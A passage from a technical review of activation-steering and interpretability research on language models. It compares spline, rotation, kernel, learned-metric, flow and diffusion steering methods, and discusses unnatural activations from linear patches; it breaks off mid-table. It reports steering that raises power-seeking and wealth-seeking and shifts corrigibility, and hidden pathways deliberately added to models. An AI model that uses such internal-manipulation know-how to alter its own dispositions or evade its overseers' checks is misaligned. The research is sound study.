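They then fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each answer, they averaged the model's probability for each of the seven days and for all other tokens combined, then took square roots so that ordinary distance would measure how much two distributions differ. When the answer is Friday, the model puts most of its probability on Friday and much of the rest on the neighbouring days, so the outputs also form a loop.

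For weekdays, distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output curve, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances between the same activation vectors. The 0.99 is limited evidence that the curves match, because any two curves that pass through the days in the same order, in steps of about equal length, would have a correlation close to 1. For letters and ages, the researchers also took the order from the labels. Even averages scattered at random in all 64 dimensions would then give a high correlation, since the steps between them would be about equally long.

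The method needs labelled answers in a known order, a requirement that *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) removes by learning the geometry.

### Steering from one answer to another

To steer between two days, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the vector at the last token with each of 50 points along a path, and averaged the outputs over 16 questions. Along the spline, probability moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, which the researchers call teleportation. Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of unrelated tokens exceeded that of any single answer.

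At each of the 50 points, they measured the distance from the output distribution *p* to the nearest distribution *q* on the output curve, as −log Σ√(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ), and then added up the distances. The weekday totals averaged 0.34 for the spline and 0.93 for the straight line. An even split between two days is 0.35 from certainty about one of them, so fewer than three such points out of 50 would add up to 0.93. The averages include pairs of neighbouring days, for which the two paths are nearly the same.

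The two steering methods differ in more than the shape of the path. Spline steering replaced only the 64 components and kept the rest of each question's activation vector, while straight-line steering replaced the whole vector. A straight line within the same 64 components would have been a fairer baseline.

Part of the spline's advantage also comes from how it is fitted. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes exactly through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model outputs those days, as expected. Three straight segments joining the same four averages would pass through them too, and on the unit circle they would stay at least 0.90 from the centre. The experiment supports moving through the known values in order, but it doesn't show that the path should bend between neighbours.

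Wurgaft and colleagues justify the curve by treating steering as a search for the shortest path, with distance weighted more heavily in regions that natural activations rarely visit. This explains why a path should avoid the middle of the circle. But if natural activations form seven clusters with empty space between them, both an arc and a straight segment from one day to the next must cross that empty space, and the arc has no clear advantage.

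### Working backwards from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, which they call pullback. They chose 20 evenly spaced distributions on the output curve between two answers, then optimised a path of activation vectors to produce them. The optimiser started from the straight line and had no access to the spline.

For weekdays, the optimised path matched the spline with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. R² here is 1 minus the ratio of the path's squared distance from the spline to the path's variance. The table gives the results for all four tasks, with the straight-line figure second in each pair.

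| Task | Correlation of distances | Total deviation from natural outputs | R² with the spline in the reverse test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

The reverse test is better evidence than the ordered outputs, because nothing forced the optimised path through the averages for the days in between. However, the R² counts only the directions in which the spline path extends, so drift in other directions doesn't lower it. For months, letters and ages, the researchers also had to add a small penalty to keep the optimiser from using unusually long vectors, which suggests that natural outputs don't always require activations near the curve.

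All of these experiments change the answer just before the model gives it. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test intermediate variables, which DAS is usually used to find.

### A grid of words and a car in a valley

The same approach works on surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words, such as "film" and "rain", to the nodes of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama 2,048 words from a random walk on it. With enough context, the model predicts words adjacent to the current one on the grid, and its activations form a curved sheet. When they fitted a surface to the sheet and steered along one of its coordinates, the predicted position moved up or down the grid but stayed in the same column. Steering along straight lines again made the predicted position jump. Since the words have no such arrangement in ordinary text, Llama must have built the sheet from the prompt.

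The experiment on a continuous variable used a small recurrent network trained to predict video frames from Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a car must build up momentum to escape a valley. Moving the network's encoding of the scene along a spline made the car climb smoothly in the decoded frames. Moving it along a straight line made the car blurred or ambiguous before it jumped to its destination. Both paths replaced the whole encoding, so this comparison avoids the mismatch in the language experiments. Car positions between two known ones also have an obvious meaning, so the smooth frames are better evidence for a continuous code than a smooth change between weekdays is.

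In the reverse test on Mountain Car, the optimised paths stayed an average of 0.29 from the activation curve, compared with 2.22 for straight lines. This result adds less evidence because the researchers had defined the output distribution by the encoding's distances to points on that same curve, so a path with natural outputs almost has to stay close to it.

### Steering an estimate of a mean

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, made a similar comparison in a language model. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. The researchers call the model's implicit estimate of the mean and standard deviation a belief. As the mean goes from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activation vectors trace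 a curve.

They then steered vectors for a mean of 300 towards those for 700. Along the straight line, the outputs were much more spread out by the time their mean reached 500. Along a spline through the averages, the standard deviation stayed close to 100 as the mean moved to 500. An independent reproduction, *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* (2026), got the same result. Even with the original code, it could not reproduce the reported accuracy of a related method, which estimates the probe for a mean of 350 from the probes for 300 and 400.

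The extra spread is not an inevitable result of taking the midpoint. After the last layer, where this steering took place, only a normalisation step and a linear map remain, so averaging two vectors roughly averages their logits. For exact normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and the same standard deviation, averaging the logits gives

½[(*x* − 300)² + (*x* − 700)²] = (*x* − 500)² + 40,000.

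The constant doesn't affect the probabilities, so the result is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the original standard deviation. The extra spread therefore probably arises where the model's outputs depart from a normal distribution, such as at numbers far from the mean.

The spread can also widen without steering. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of the list from 300 to 700 partway through, the mean of the model's outputs adjusted quickly, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. The model therefore also leaves the curve when it revises its own estimate. The spline is better for changing the mean alone, but steering along the straight line may produce outputs like those of a model partway through such a revision.

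### Seven steps around the weekday ring

Unlike means and car positions, days of the week have no intermediate values. If the weekday ring is continuous, the points between days must represent something else, such as the time of day or uncertainty about which day it is.

Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of spline in Llama-3.1-8B, but steered at layer 2 instead of layer 28. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", changed the vector at the weekday token, and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. As they moved the vector around the ring at a constant speed, the output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly between days.

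They also measured how much a tiny change at layer 2 affects the vector at layer 28. This sensitivity was low in seven regions, one for each day, which extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. For changes along the ring, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive between days as at the days themselves. Over all directions together, the ratio was only 1.12. The two ratios were 6.7 and 1.3 in Mistral 7B. In GPT-2 XL they were 1.34 and 1.01, so the contrast there appeared only along the ring.

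To test whether the steps only reflect the seven weekday names in the model's vocabulary, Gupta and colleagues excluded those names from the output and recalculated the probabilities. The effect became smaller, but the seven peaks remained.

Gupta and colleagues interpret low sensitivity as a sign that an activation is natural. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found that trained transformers have regions in which small changes hardly affect the output, with sharp boundaries between them. But they accept that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural activations, and *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) found that local sensitivity alone did not distinguish natural from synthetic activations. The steps are therefore better evidence of how later layers respond to the ring than of which points on it occur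 naturally.

### Clock times, uncertainty and ordinary text

The earlier evidence for continuity was the Mistral plot by Engels and colleagues, in which "very early" and "very late" shifted a weekday towards its neighbours. They made the plot from layer 30 without intervening on the model.

Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift in Llama with 22 clock times, in sentences such as "It was 7pm on Monday", but no time moved the angle by more than 6.3 degrees. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, so if a full day filled the gap between two weekdays, the earliest and latest times should move the angle by about 26 degrees in opposite directions. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts similar in size to those from the clock times.

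Almost all (99.8%) of the variation between clock times lay outside the weekday plane. To see which part the model used, the researchers steered sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving around the ring, up to halfway towards a neighbouring day, changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size along an early-to-late direction off the ring moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore seems to use a separate direction for the time of day.

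The uncertainty test used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with the vector read at the final full stop. As the two days became equally likely, the vectors moved towards the centre of the ring instead of along the arc. At an even split, they were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the sentence named one definite day. When the days were two or three apart, the vectors stayed in two clusters, each lined up with one of the days. For neighbouring days, the clusters were too close to separate cleanly, so the test is weakest on the arcs whose meaning is in question.

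Wurgaft and colleagues also found that uncertainty in Llama-3.1-70B varies along a different direction from the one around the ring. Representations of questions with larger offsets, which made the model less certain, formed separate circles stacked into a curved cylinder. Steering around the first three circles still gave the days in order, with more uncertainty on each successive circle.

Finally, Gupta and colleagues looked for intermediate points in ordinary web text. They took about 33,000 excerpts ending in a weekday and plotted the vectors at that last token. The points for each day were widely scattered, and some lay between days. They then replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average vector of the seven versions. This reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 times the radius of the ring and left seven distinct clusters, which showed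 that context had mostly shifted the whole ring without turning it.

Part of this shift lies in the weekday plane, so swapping the plane would copy the source's context along with its day. The subspace swap would therefore not isolate the weekday perfectly, even though the ring is flat.

### Why the steps disappear near the output

Gupta and colleagues repeated their sensitivity test with the questions Wurgaft and colleagues had used. Steering the weekday token at layer 2 still produced steps, and steering the last token at layer 28 still produced a smooth change. The prompts therefore don't explain the difference between the studies.

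Wurgaft and colleagues' outputs probably change smoothly because of the layer they steered, layer 28. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) notes that flat regions become more pronounced as the distance between the changed layer and the measured layer grows. Little computation remains at layer 28, so gradual changes in the vector produce gradual changes in the logits whether or not the intermediate points mean anything. The smooth outputs are therefore weak evidence that the weekday ring is continuous.

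But comparing layer 2 with layer 28 also compares two variables, because the weekday token holds the day in the question and the last token holds the answer. In Gupta and colleagues' test, steering the weekday token stopped working by layer 22, and steering the last token did not work before layer 18, the layer where Feucht and colleagues found the sum.

The steps at layer 2 also don't rule out a continuous representation in a later layer. At layer 2, the token is always one of seven names and few layers have added context, so gaps between the names are expected. The tests of uncertainty and ordinary text are better evidence about later layers because they used layer 28, and they also found clusters. For weekdays in Llama, the evidence favours seven states arranged in a circle, although the arcs between them could represent something that nobody has tested.

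*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tested splines for days and years at points chosen uniformly along the curve, including points between known values. Spline steering was competitive with the best of the ten methods compared, though no method consistently did better than prompting the model. The concept score measures whether the resulting text is about days at all, so a high score doesn't show that a point between Monday and Tuesday has an intermediate meaning.

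A stronger test would be to fit the spline without some values, then steer to their predicted positions at an early layer. In the experiment on lists of numbers, for example, one could fit the curve without lists whose mean is near 500, steer to the gap, and check whether the model predicts numbers around 500 with the right spread. Kantamneni and Tegmark also left numbers out when fitting their helix, but they checked only where the missing numbers fell, not whether the model could use those positions.

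## Nonlinear intervention methods that learn their own geometry

Fitting a spline requires labelled values in a known order, which days of the week have but truthfulness and power-seeking don't. Several newer methods instead learn from examples how to move an activation vector, or assume a simple shape such as a sphere. They often steer a model better than adding a fixed vector does, but most of the gains can be explained without a curved representation in the network.

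### Rotating a vector instead of adding to it

Standard steering adds a multiple of a unit vector *s* to the activation vector, where *s* is usually the normalised difference between average activations with and without a concept. This changes both the angle and the length of the activation vector, whereas a rotation changes only the angle.

Suppose *s* = (1, 0), so the second coordinate holds everything unrelated to the concept, and the activation vector is (3, 4). The table compares adding 5*s* with rotating by 26.6 degrees, for this vector and for one twice as long.

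| Edit | (3, 4) becomes | Angle to *s* | (6, 8) becomes | Angle to *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 53.1° | (6, 8) | 53.1° |
| Add 5*s* | (8, 4) | 26.6° | (11, 8) | 36.0° |
| Rotate by 26.6° | (4.47, 2.24) | 26.6° | (8.94, 4.47) | 26.6° |

Addition turns the longer vector less, so the same steering strength affects tokens differently. Rotation turns both vectors by the same angle, but it shrinks the unrelated coordinate from 4 to 2.24.

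*Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (Pham and Nguyen, 2024) learns an angle for each activation. It builds the turn from a Householder reflection, which mirrors a vector in a hyperplane and so preserves its length, and it reports better results on several safety benchmarks. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within one fixed plane. *Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) rotates them along the shortest arc towards the concept's direction. According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), the method rotates an activation only when it leans far enough towards the opposite direction. *Spherical Steering* reports a 10% gain over addition-based methods on three multiple-choice benchmarks (TruthfulQA, COPA and StoryCloze).

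These methods assume that an activation vector's length carries little information about the concept. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Linear probes did about as well on vectors rescaled to unit length as on the originals, and probes that saw only the length performed near chance. A related assumption, that lengths barely vary within a layer, is less well supported. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) found little variation in four models, but Aparin and Gaintseva found much more in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen.

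They also gave addition a fairer chance by choosing its strength separately for each token. For a vector of length *r* whose cosine with *s* is *c*, the strength that brings the cosine to a target *q* is

α = *r*(√(1 − *c*²) · *q*/√(1 − *q*²) − *c*).

With the same target, this edit and a rotation produce vectors that have the same direction and differ only in length. At high strengths, rotation increased prediction error and reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test more than this edit did. Lengthening the rotated vectors by 20% reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of about 1.8 at *q* = 0.7 and hardly changed the steering effect. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that keeping the length fixed leaves less room for other information, as with the shrunken coordinate in the example.

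Rotation had the highest task scores in their study even at *q* = 0.5, and in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) it defended against harmful prompts better than a matched additive edit. But neither result suggests a curved code, because the concept is still a single direction and both edits stay in the plane that contains *s* and the activation vector.

### Curves from a polynomial kernel

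Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, do use a curve. Their method relies on a kernel, a function that gives the dot product of two vectors after a nonlinear transformation without computing the transformation. They use

k(*x*, *y*) = (*x* · *y* + *b*)^*p*, with *p* = 2 or 3.

For vectors of two numbers, with *p* = 2 and *b* = 0, this is the ordinary dot product after each vector (*x*₁, *x*₂) becomes (*x*₁², √2*x*₁*x*₂, *x*₂²). A straight line through these squares and products generally corresponds to a curve through the original activations. The algorithm has four steps:

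1. Collect activations from examples with and without a behaviour, and find the principal components of the transformed vectors.
2. Average each class in this reduced space, and take the direction from one average to the other.
3. For each new token, map the activation into the space, move it along that direction, and map it back with an approximate inverse.
4. Add back whatever part of the original activation the reduced space could not represent.

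With *p* = 1, this is ordinary linear steering within a few principal components. The method needs two labelled classes but not ordered values.

To show that activations are curved, Raval and colleagues divide the shortest distance between two points along the data by the straight-line distance. On a flat surface, this ratio would be 1. On the weekday circle, the arc from Monday to Thursday is 2.69 times the radius and the straight line is 1.95 times the radius, so the ratio is 1.38.

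For real activations, they trained a group of variational autoencoders, networks that compress each vector into a short code and then decode it. A path through the codes counts as long if the decoded vector moves far or if decoder uncertainty is high along the way. They averaged the ratio over 500 random pairs for each of four behaviours and found many values well above 1.

However, their ratio uses the straight-line distance between the codes rather than between the activation vectors. If an autoencoder halved all its codes and adjusted its decoder to compensate, the ratio would double even though the activations had not changed. A ratio above 1 therefore doesn't establish that the activations are curved. Even a correctly scaled ratio wouldn't show that linear swaps fail, since swapping the weekday plane works despite a ratio of 1.38.

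In a synthetic test on patches of a sphere, Curveball and linear steering did about equally well at low curvature. At high curvature, Curveball strayed a third as far from the data as linear steering did. However, Raval and colleagues raised the curvature by shrinking the sphere 200-fold but kept the same range of steering strengths. Linear steering may have failed partly because its steps were too long for the smaller spheres.

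The next table gives the results on two language models. The first four rows show the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the target behaviour. The other rows show the increase in a trait score that a language-model judge assigned out of 100.

| Behaviour or trait | Curveball, Llama-3.2-1B | Linear, Llama-3.2-1B | Curveball, Phi-3.5-mini | Linear, Phi-3.5-mini |
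|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball won ten of the sixteen comparisons, lost five and tied one, which doesn't support the paper's claim that it wins consistently. The largest gain, on corrigibility in Phi, came against a linear baseline that had almost no effect on any behaviour in that model.

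Raval and colleagues explain the gains by showing that activations fall into clusters, each with its own best steering direction. A method that used several straight directions could also exploit these clusters. Their example, corrigibility in Llama, is an odd choice because linear steering did better there.

### Shortest paths under a learned metric

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* learns a metric, a rule that assigns a length to each small movement in activation space. An encoder φ turns activation vectors into codes, and training makes the distance between two codes match the difference between the model's output distributions. The metric is *J*ᵀ*J* + ε*I*, where *J* is the matrix of φ's derivatives. Movements that change the output are therefore long under this metric, while the lengths of other movements depend only on the small ε term. To steer between two answers, an optimiser adjusts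 a path of 50 points to minimise its total length. The method needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven weekday names, but not their order or a label for each prompt.

The paper tested this at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the four tasks that Wurgaft and colleagues had used for splines. In the table, lower deviation and higher probability are better.

| Task | Deviation from natural outputs: line / spline / learned path | Probability of the target at the end: line and spline / learned path |
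|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 / 0.101 / 0.009 | 0.05 / 0.20 |
| Months | 0.112 / 0.115 / 0.046 | 0.13 / 0.47 |
| Letters | 0.026 / 0.023 / 0.035 | 0.06 / 0.07 |
| Ages | 0.188 / 0.208 / 0.531 | 0.14 / 0.79 |

On letters and ages, the straight-line baselines kept the model's outputs closer to natural ones than the learned path did. The paper attributes this to the baselines barely changing the model's behavior.

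The comparison is unequal, because the line and the spline changed only 64 principal components, while the learned path replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation vector. All three paths end at the average activation for the target answer, so the learned path's higher probability there must come from replacing more of the vector, not from the route. The spline baseline also performed far worse than in the original experiments, where it moved the output through the days in order. Here, fewer than 5% of the points along it made any weekday the most likely next token.

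No version of the learned method that the paper tried within the 64 components did better than the straight line. The paper did not test a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions. For the weekday task, it also replaced the learned metric with an exact one, computed by differentiating through the model's last layers. The paths found with the two metrics differed by 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints. The paper takes this as evidence that the encoder had learned the right geometry, but the paths would also agree if both were almost straight.

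### Flow-based steering

A flow moves an activation vector in several small steps and recalculates the direction at each one. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, train a network *v* that takes the current activations, the time and a description of the concept in plain English. It then applies

h_{k+1} = h_k + (*T*/*N*) · v(h_k, *kT*/*N*, concept)

for *N* steps, where *T* sets the strength. If *v* always gave the same vector for a concept, this would be ordinary addition. Training rewards the flow when the language model writes the desired text, and it doesn't require the edited activations to look natural.

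Jin and colleagues trained the flow on about 16,000 concepts and tested it with AxBench, in which a language model scores each response from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instructions and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. On concepts absent from training, the flow scored 1.015 with Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.762 for prompting and 0.608 for HyperSteer, a network that generates one steering vector per description. With the larger Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 1.091, close to the flow's 1.113. Adding the difference between class averages scored only 0.178 with the 2B model and 0.322 with the 9B model, even on concepts for which it had training examples.

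The flow's paths bend, with early steps pointing in quite different directions from later ones. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence about the geometry of activation space, but the language model receives only the final vector, so any other path to it would produce the same text.

The gain from extra steps is better evidence that the edit needs to be complex. The score fell to 0.837 with one step, while ten steps gave 1.020, about the same as the usual three. But the one-step version passes the activations through the network once instead of three times, so it uses less computation as well as taking a straighter path.

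*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) makes the edit depend on context in another way, by training small changes to the model's attention weights. On AxBench this beat prompting in all six models tested, scoring 1.51 to 1.62 against 0.97 to 1.53, but the two were nearly equal on a personality benchmark. For some concepts, the average edit pointed in a different direction from the standard steering vector. Jafari and colleagues caution that this doesn't rule out another fixed direction that would work.

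### Pulling an edited vector back towards natural ones

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, keep the linear edit and then try to repair the damage it does. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate images, on a billion activation vectors from Llama models. After adding a steering vector to an activation, they mix the result half and half with random noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise in 20 steps, which should produce a similar but more natural activation.

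They tested this on 500 SAE directions and three personality traits in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and on positive sentiment in a 1-billion-parameter one. At equal fluency, steering with the repair generally expressed the concept more strongly than the same steering without it. For an "evil" persona, for example, the repair allowed a steering strength of 3 instead of 2 at the same fluency. On sentiment, the repair helped most when steering was strong, with a vector at least as long as a typical activation.

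The repair does little harm to unedited vectors. Applying it to every token raised the 8-billion-parameter model's prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for an SAE's reconstructions. However, the diffusion model handles each token separately, without the surrounding context, so it could produce a vector that would be natural in some other text but not in this one.

### What successful steering shows

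Suppose a method steers a model towards Thursday on the prompt "Two days from Monday is". If the method has changed the starting day to Thursday, the model should answer Saturday. If it has only made the model more likely to mention Thursday, the model will answer Thursday. A benchmark that scores how strongly the text expresses "Thursday" would give a higher score to the second outcome, even though that outcome is no evidence that the method found the variable for the starting day.

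Most of the experiments above measure only the strength of a concept in the output. The onion edit was more informative because it predicted the whole output list for each change of one token. Flexible methods also need to rule out structure of their own, as the reversible-network alignment maps showed when they aligned an algorithm with random models. Each method leaves a different gap:

| Method | Extra test |
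|---|---|
| Rotation | Rotate by the angle between two ordinary inputs, and check that the output takes the second input's value while unrelated answers stay the same |
| Polynomial kernel | Compare it with a separate straight direction for each cluster, then test the starting-day prediction |
| Learned metric | Compare it with a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions, then repeat the test at an earlier layer, where the model has not yet computed the answer |
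| Flow | Compare it with a one-step network that has as much computation, then test the starting-day prediction on kinds of question absent from training |
| Diffusion repair | Repair the result of a subspace swap whose correct answer is known, and check whether the answer survives |

A direction that steers better doesn't necessarily describe the code better either. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the best directions for reading a concept differed from the best ones for steering it, and that this was also true for rotation wherever the comparison was possible. An edit that adapts to each input may also beat a fixed vector simply because inputs respond differently to steering. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports such differences across 100 concepts, even when the steering directions were well aligned.

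An edit may produce the predicted answer through a mechanism the model never normally uses. Liu and Chen (2026) demonstrated this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to four language models, all inactive on every benchmark prompt. When they trained DAS on a gender-pronoun task, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on the added pathways, as long as the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual behaviour. DAS searches only linear subspaces, so a more flexible method would probably find such shortcuts at least as easily.

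Keeping the edited vector close to natural ones may not prevent this. On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural activation was worse than chance at identifying the false successes. Liu and Chen had more success with a test that restricts each neuron in later layers to the range it takes on ordinary inputs with the same output. If the edit's effect then disappears, it probably depended on an unnatural pathway. The test was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

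In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. The share was about 30% in Qwen2.5-7B when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the subspace the model normally uses for subject–verb agreement. They did not run the test on kernel, flow or rotation methods.

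## Distribution checks: linear patches that produce unnatural activations

An ordinary linear swap can activate hidden pathways like the ones Liu and Chen added to language models. The swap joins part of one activation vector to part of another, and the network may never produce that combination on a real input. Later layers may be unaffected by the difference, or they may respond in a way they normally never do. If they respond abnormally, the output is poor evidence of how the network normally computes.

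### Mixing coordinates from two natural vectors

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that patching can combine natural activations into an unnatural one for almost any shape the natural activations form. For example, suppose the natural activation vectors for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius *r* around a centre *c*. The source is *c* + *u* and the base is *c* + *v*, where *u* and *v* each have length at most *r*. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives *c* + (*u*₁, *v*₂), whose distance from the centre, √(*u*₁² + *v*₂²), can exceed *r*.

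If *u* = (*r*, 0) and *v* = (0, *r*), both vectors lie on the edge of the disc, and the patched point is √(*r*² + *r*²) = *r*√2 from the origin, 41% further out than any natural vector. For points drawn evenly from the disc, only about 9% of patches land outside it. But if the natural vectors lie only on the edge, as in a continuous circular code, almost every patch leaves the circle, with half landing outside it and half inside. Straight-line steering between weekdays also lands inside the circle.

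A linear patch can produce an unnatural activation unless the shape formed by natural activations contains every combination of the values that its coordinates can take. Among convex shapes (those with no dents or holes), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. Some sets of separate points also meet it, such as the four corners of a square aligned with the axes.

This theorem covers swaps of every group of coordinates. If a researcher always swaps the same subspace, the natural vectors need only include every combination of a position in that subspace and a position in the rest of the space. Swapping the whole weekday plane meets this condition if the day varies independently of everything else, but swapping just one of the plane's coordinates doesn't.

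### How far common methods move activations

Grant and colleagues measured the problem for three methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two class averages. They applied it in Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 100 contexts, at four token positions in each layer.
- SAE reconstruction replaces an activation vector with the SAE's approximation of it. They used 2,000 vectors from layer 25 of the same model.
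- Boundless DAS is the version of DAS that learns the number of dimensions. They used 1,000 swaps in a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama.

They paired each edited vector with a natural vector it was meant to match. For an SAE, this was the original vector, and for DAS, it was a vector from inputs with the values the swap should have produced.

They then measured the straight-line distance within each pair and the earth mover's distance between the two groups, which is the smallest average distance the vectors in one group would have to move to match the other. As a baseline, they compared natural vectors with other natural vectors. All three methods produced distances above the baseline.

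Grant and colleagues do not conclude that earlier results from these methods are wrong. An activation's distance from the original is also a poor guide, on its own, to its effect on the model's output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites Gurnee's finding that an SAE reconstruction changes a model's predictions more than a random vector at the same distance from the original activation.

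### Changes that later layers ignore

Many claims are unaffected by a divergence from natural activations if the rest of the network processes the patched vector like a natural one. In the simplest case, the patched vector is a natural activation *h* plus an unnatural part *v* that the next weight matrix *W* maps to zero, so *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*.

Nonlinear layers can be insensitive to changes too. In an example from Grant and colleagues, later layers use only the sign of a variable *b*, whose size varies with another variable *a*. Suppose *b* is about 1 when *a* is low and about 3 when *a* is high. Swapping in a *b* of 1 when *a* is high creates a combination that no input produces, but the output stays the same because *b* is still positive.

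Many internal changes seem to have little effect on the outputs of real models. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* moved activations in a straight line from one prompt's vector to another's. The path typically crossed only one boundary where the output changed sharply, although hundreds or thousands of neuron gates changed sign along the way.

Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on the claim the intervention is meant to support. Swapping *b* is sound evidence that the output depends on the sign of *b*. But the swap may push an individual neuron to a value it never normally takes, so it is weaker evidence about what that neuron does.

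### A patch that opens an unused pathway

Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it produces an effect through a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive, or if it changes behaviour in a way that the experiment doesn't detect. They illustrate the first case with a small network that answers A if at least one of three units is active, and B otherwise:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5)

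unit 2 = ReLU(*h*₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

Each class has two natural vectors. The average for A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average for B is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so mean-difference patching adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) to turn a B into an A.

| Vector | *h* | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
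| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patches produce the intended answer, so a researcher who looked only at the answers would not notice that the first patch works only through unit 3, which no natural vector activates.

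As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched vector to the nearest mixture of natural A vectors. In both cases the result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which activates no unit, so the answer returns to B. They conclude that the original effect came from leaving the natural range. However, the new point is the average of the two A vectors. No input produces it either, and the network doesn't classify it as A. When a class consists of separate clusters or lies on a curve, moving a patch towards an average can therefore replace one unnatural vector with another.

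Adding a third answer, C, to the network shows how a change can go unnoticed. C becomes more likely as a separate context value rises. With the first patched vector, the network answers A when this value is below 0.75 and C above it. With natural vectors, it answers C only above 1.25. An experimenter who tested only contexts below 0.75 would find nothing wrong. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in varied contexts, but acknowledge that testing every context is impossible.

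### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that DAS can activate dormant pathways. Their toy network turns an input *x* into three hidden values, (*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which equals *x*. The value *h*₁ changes with the input but has no effect on the output, while *h*₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

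A swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 connects *h*₁ and *h*₂. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, the base's hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as after a swap of *h*₃, which normally carries the signal.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. The model has to track whether the repeated name came first or second. Some attention heads write this information to the residual stream, and later heads read it. Earlier work had found that an MLP between these heads contributes little to the task. The researchers used DAS to find one direction in the MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream.

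The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the patch reversed the preference on average.

| What the patch replaces | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
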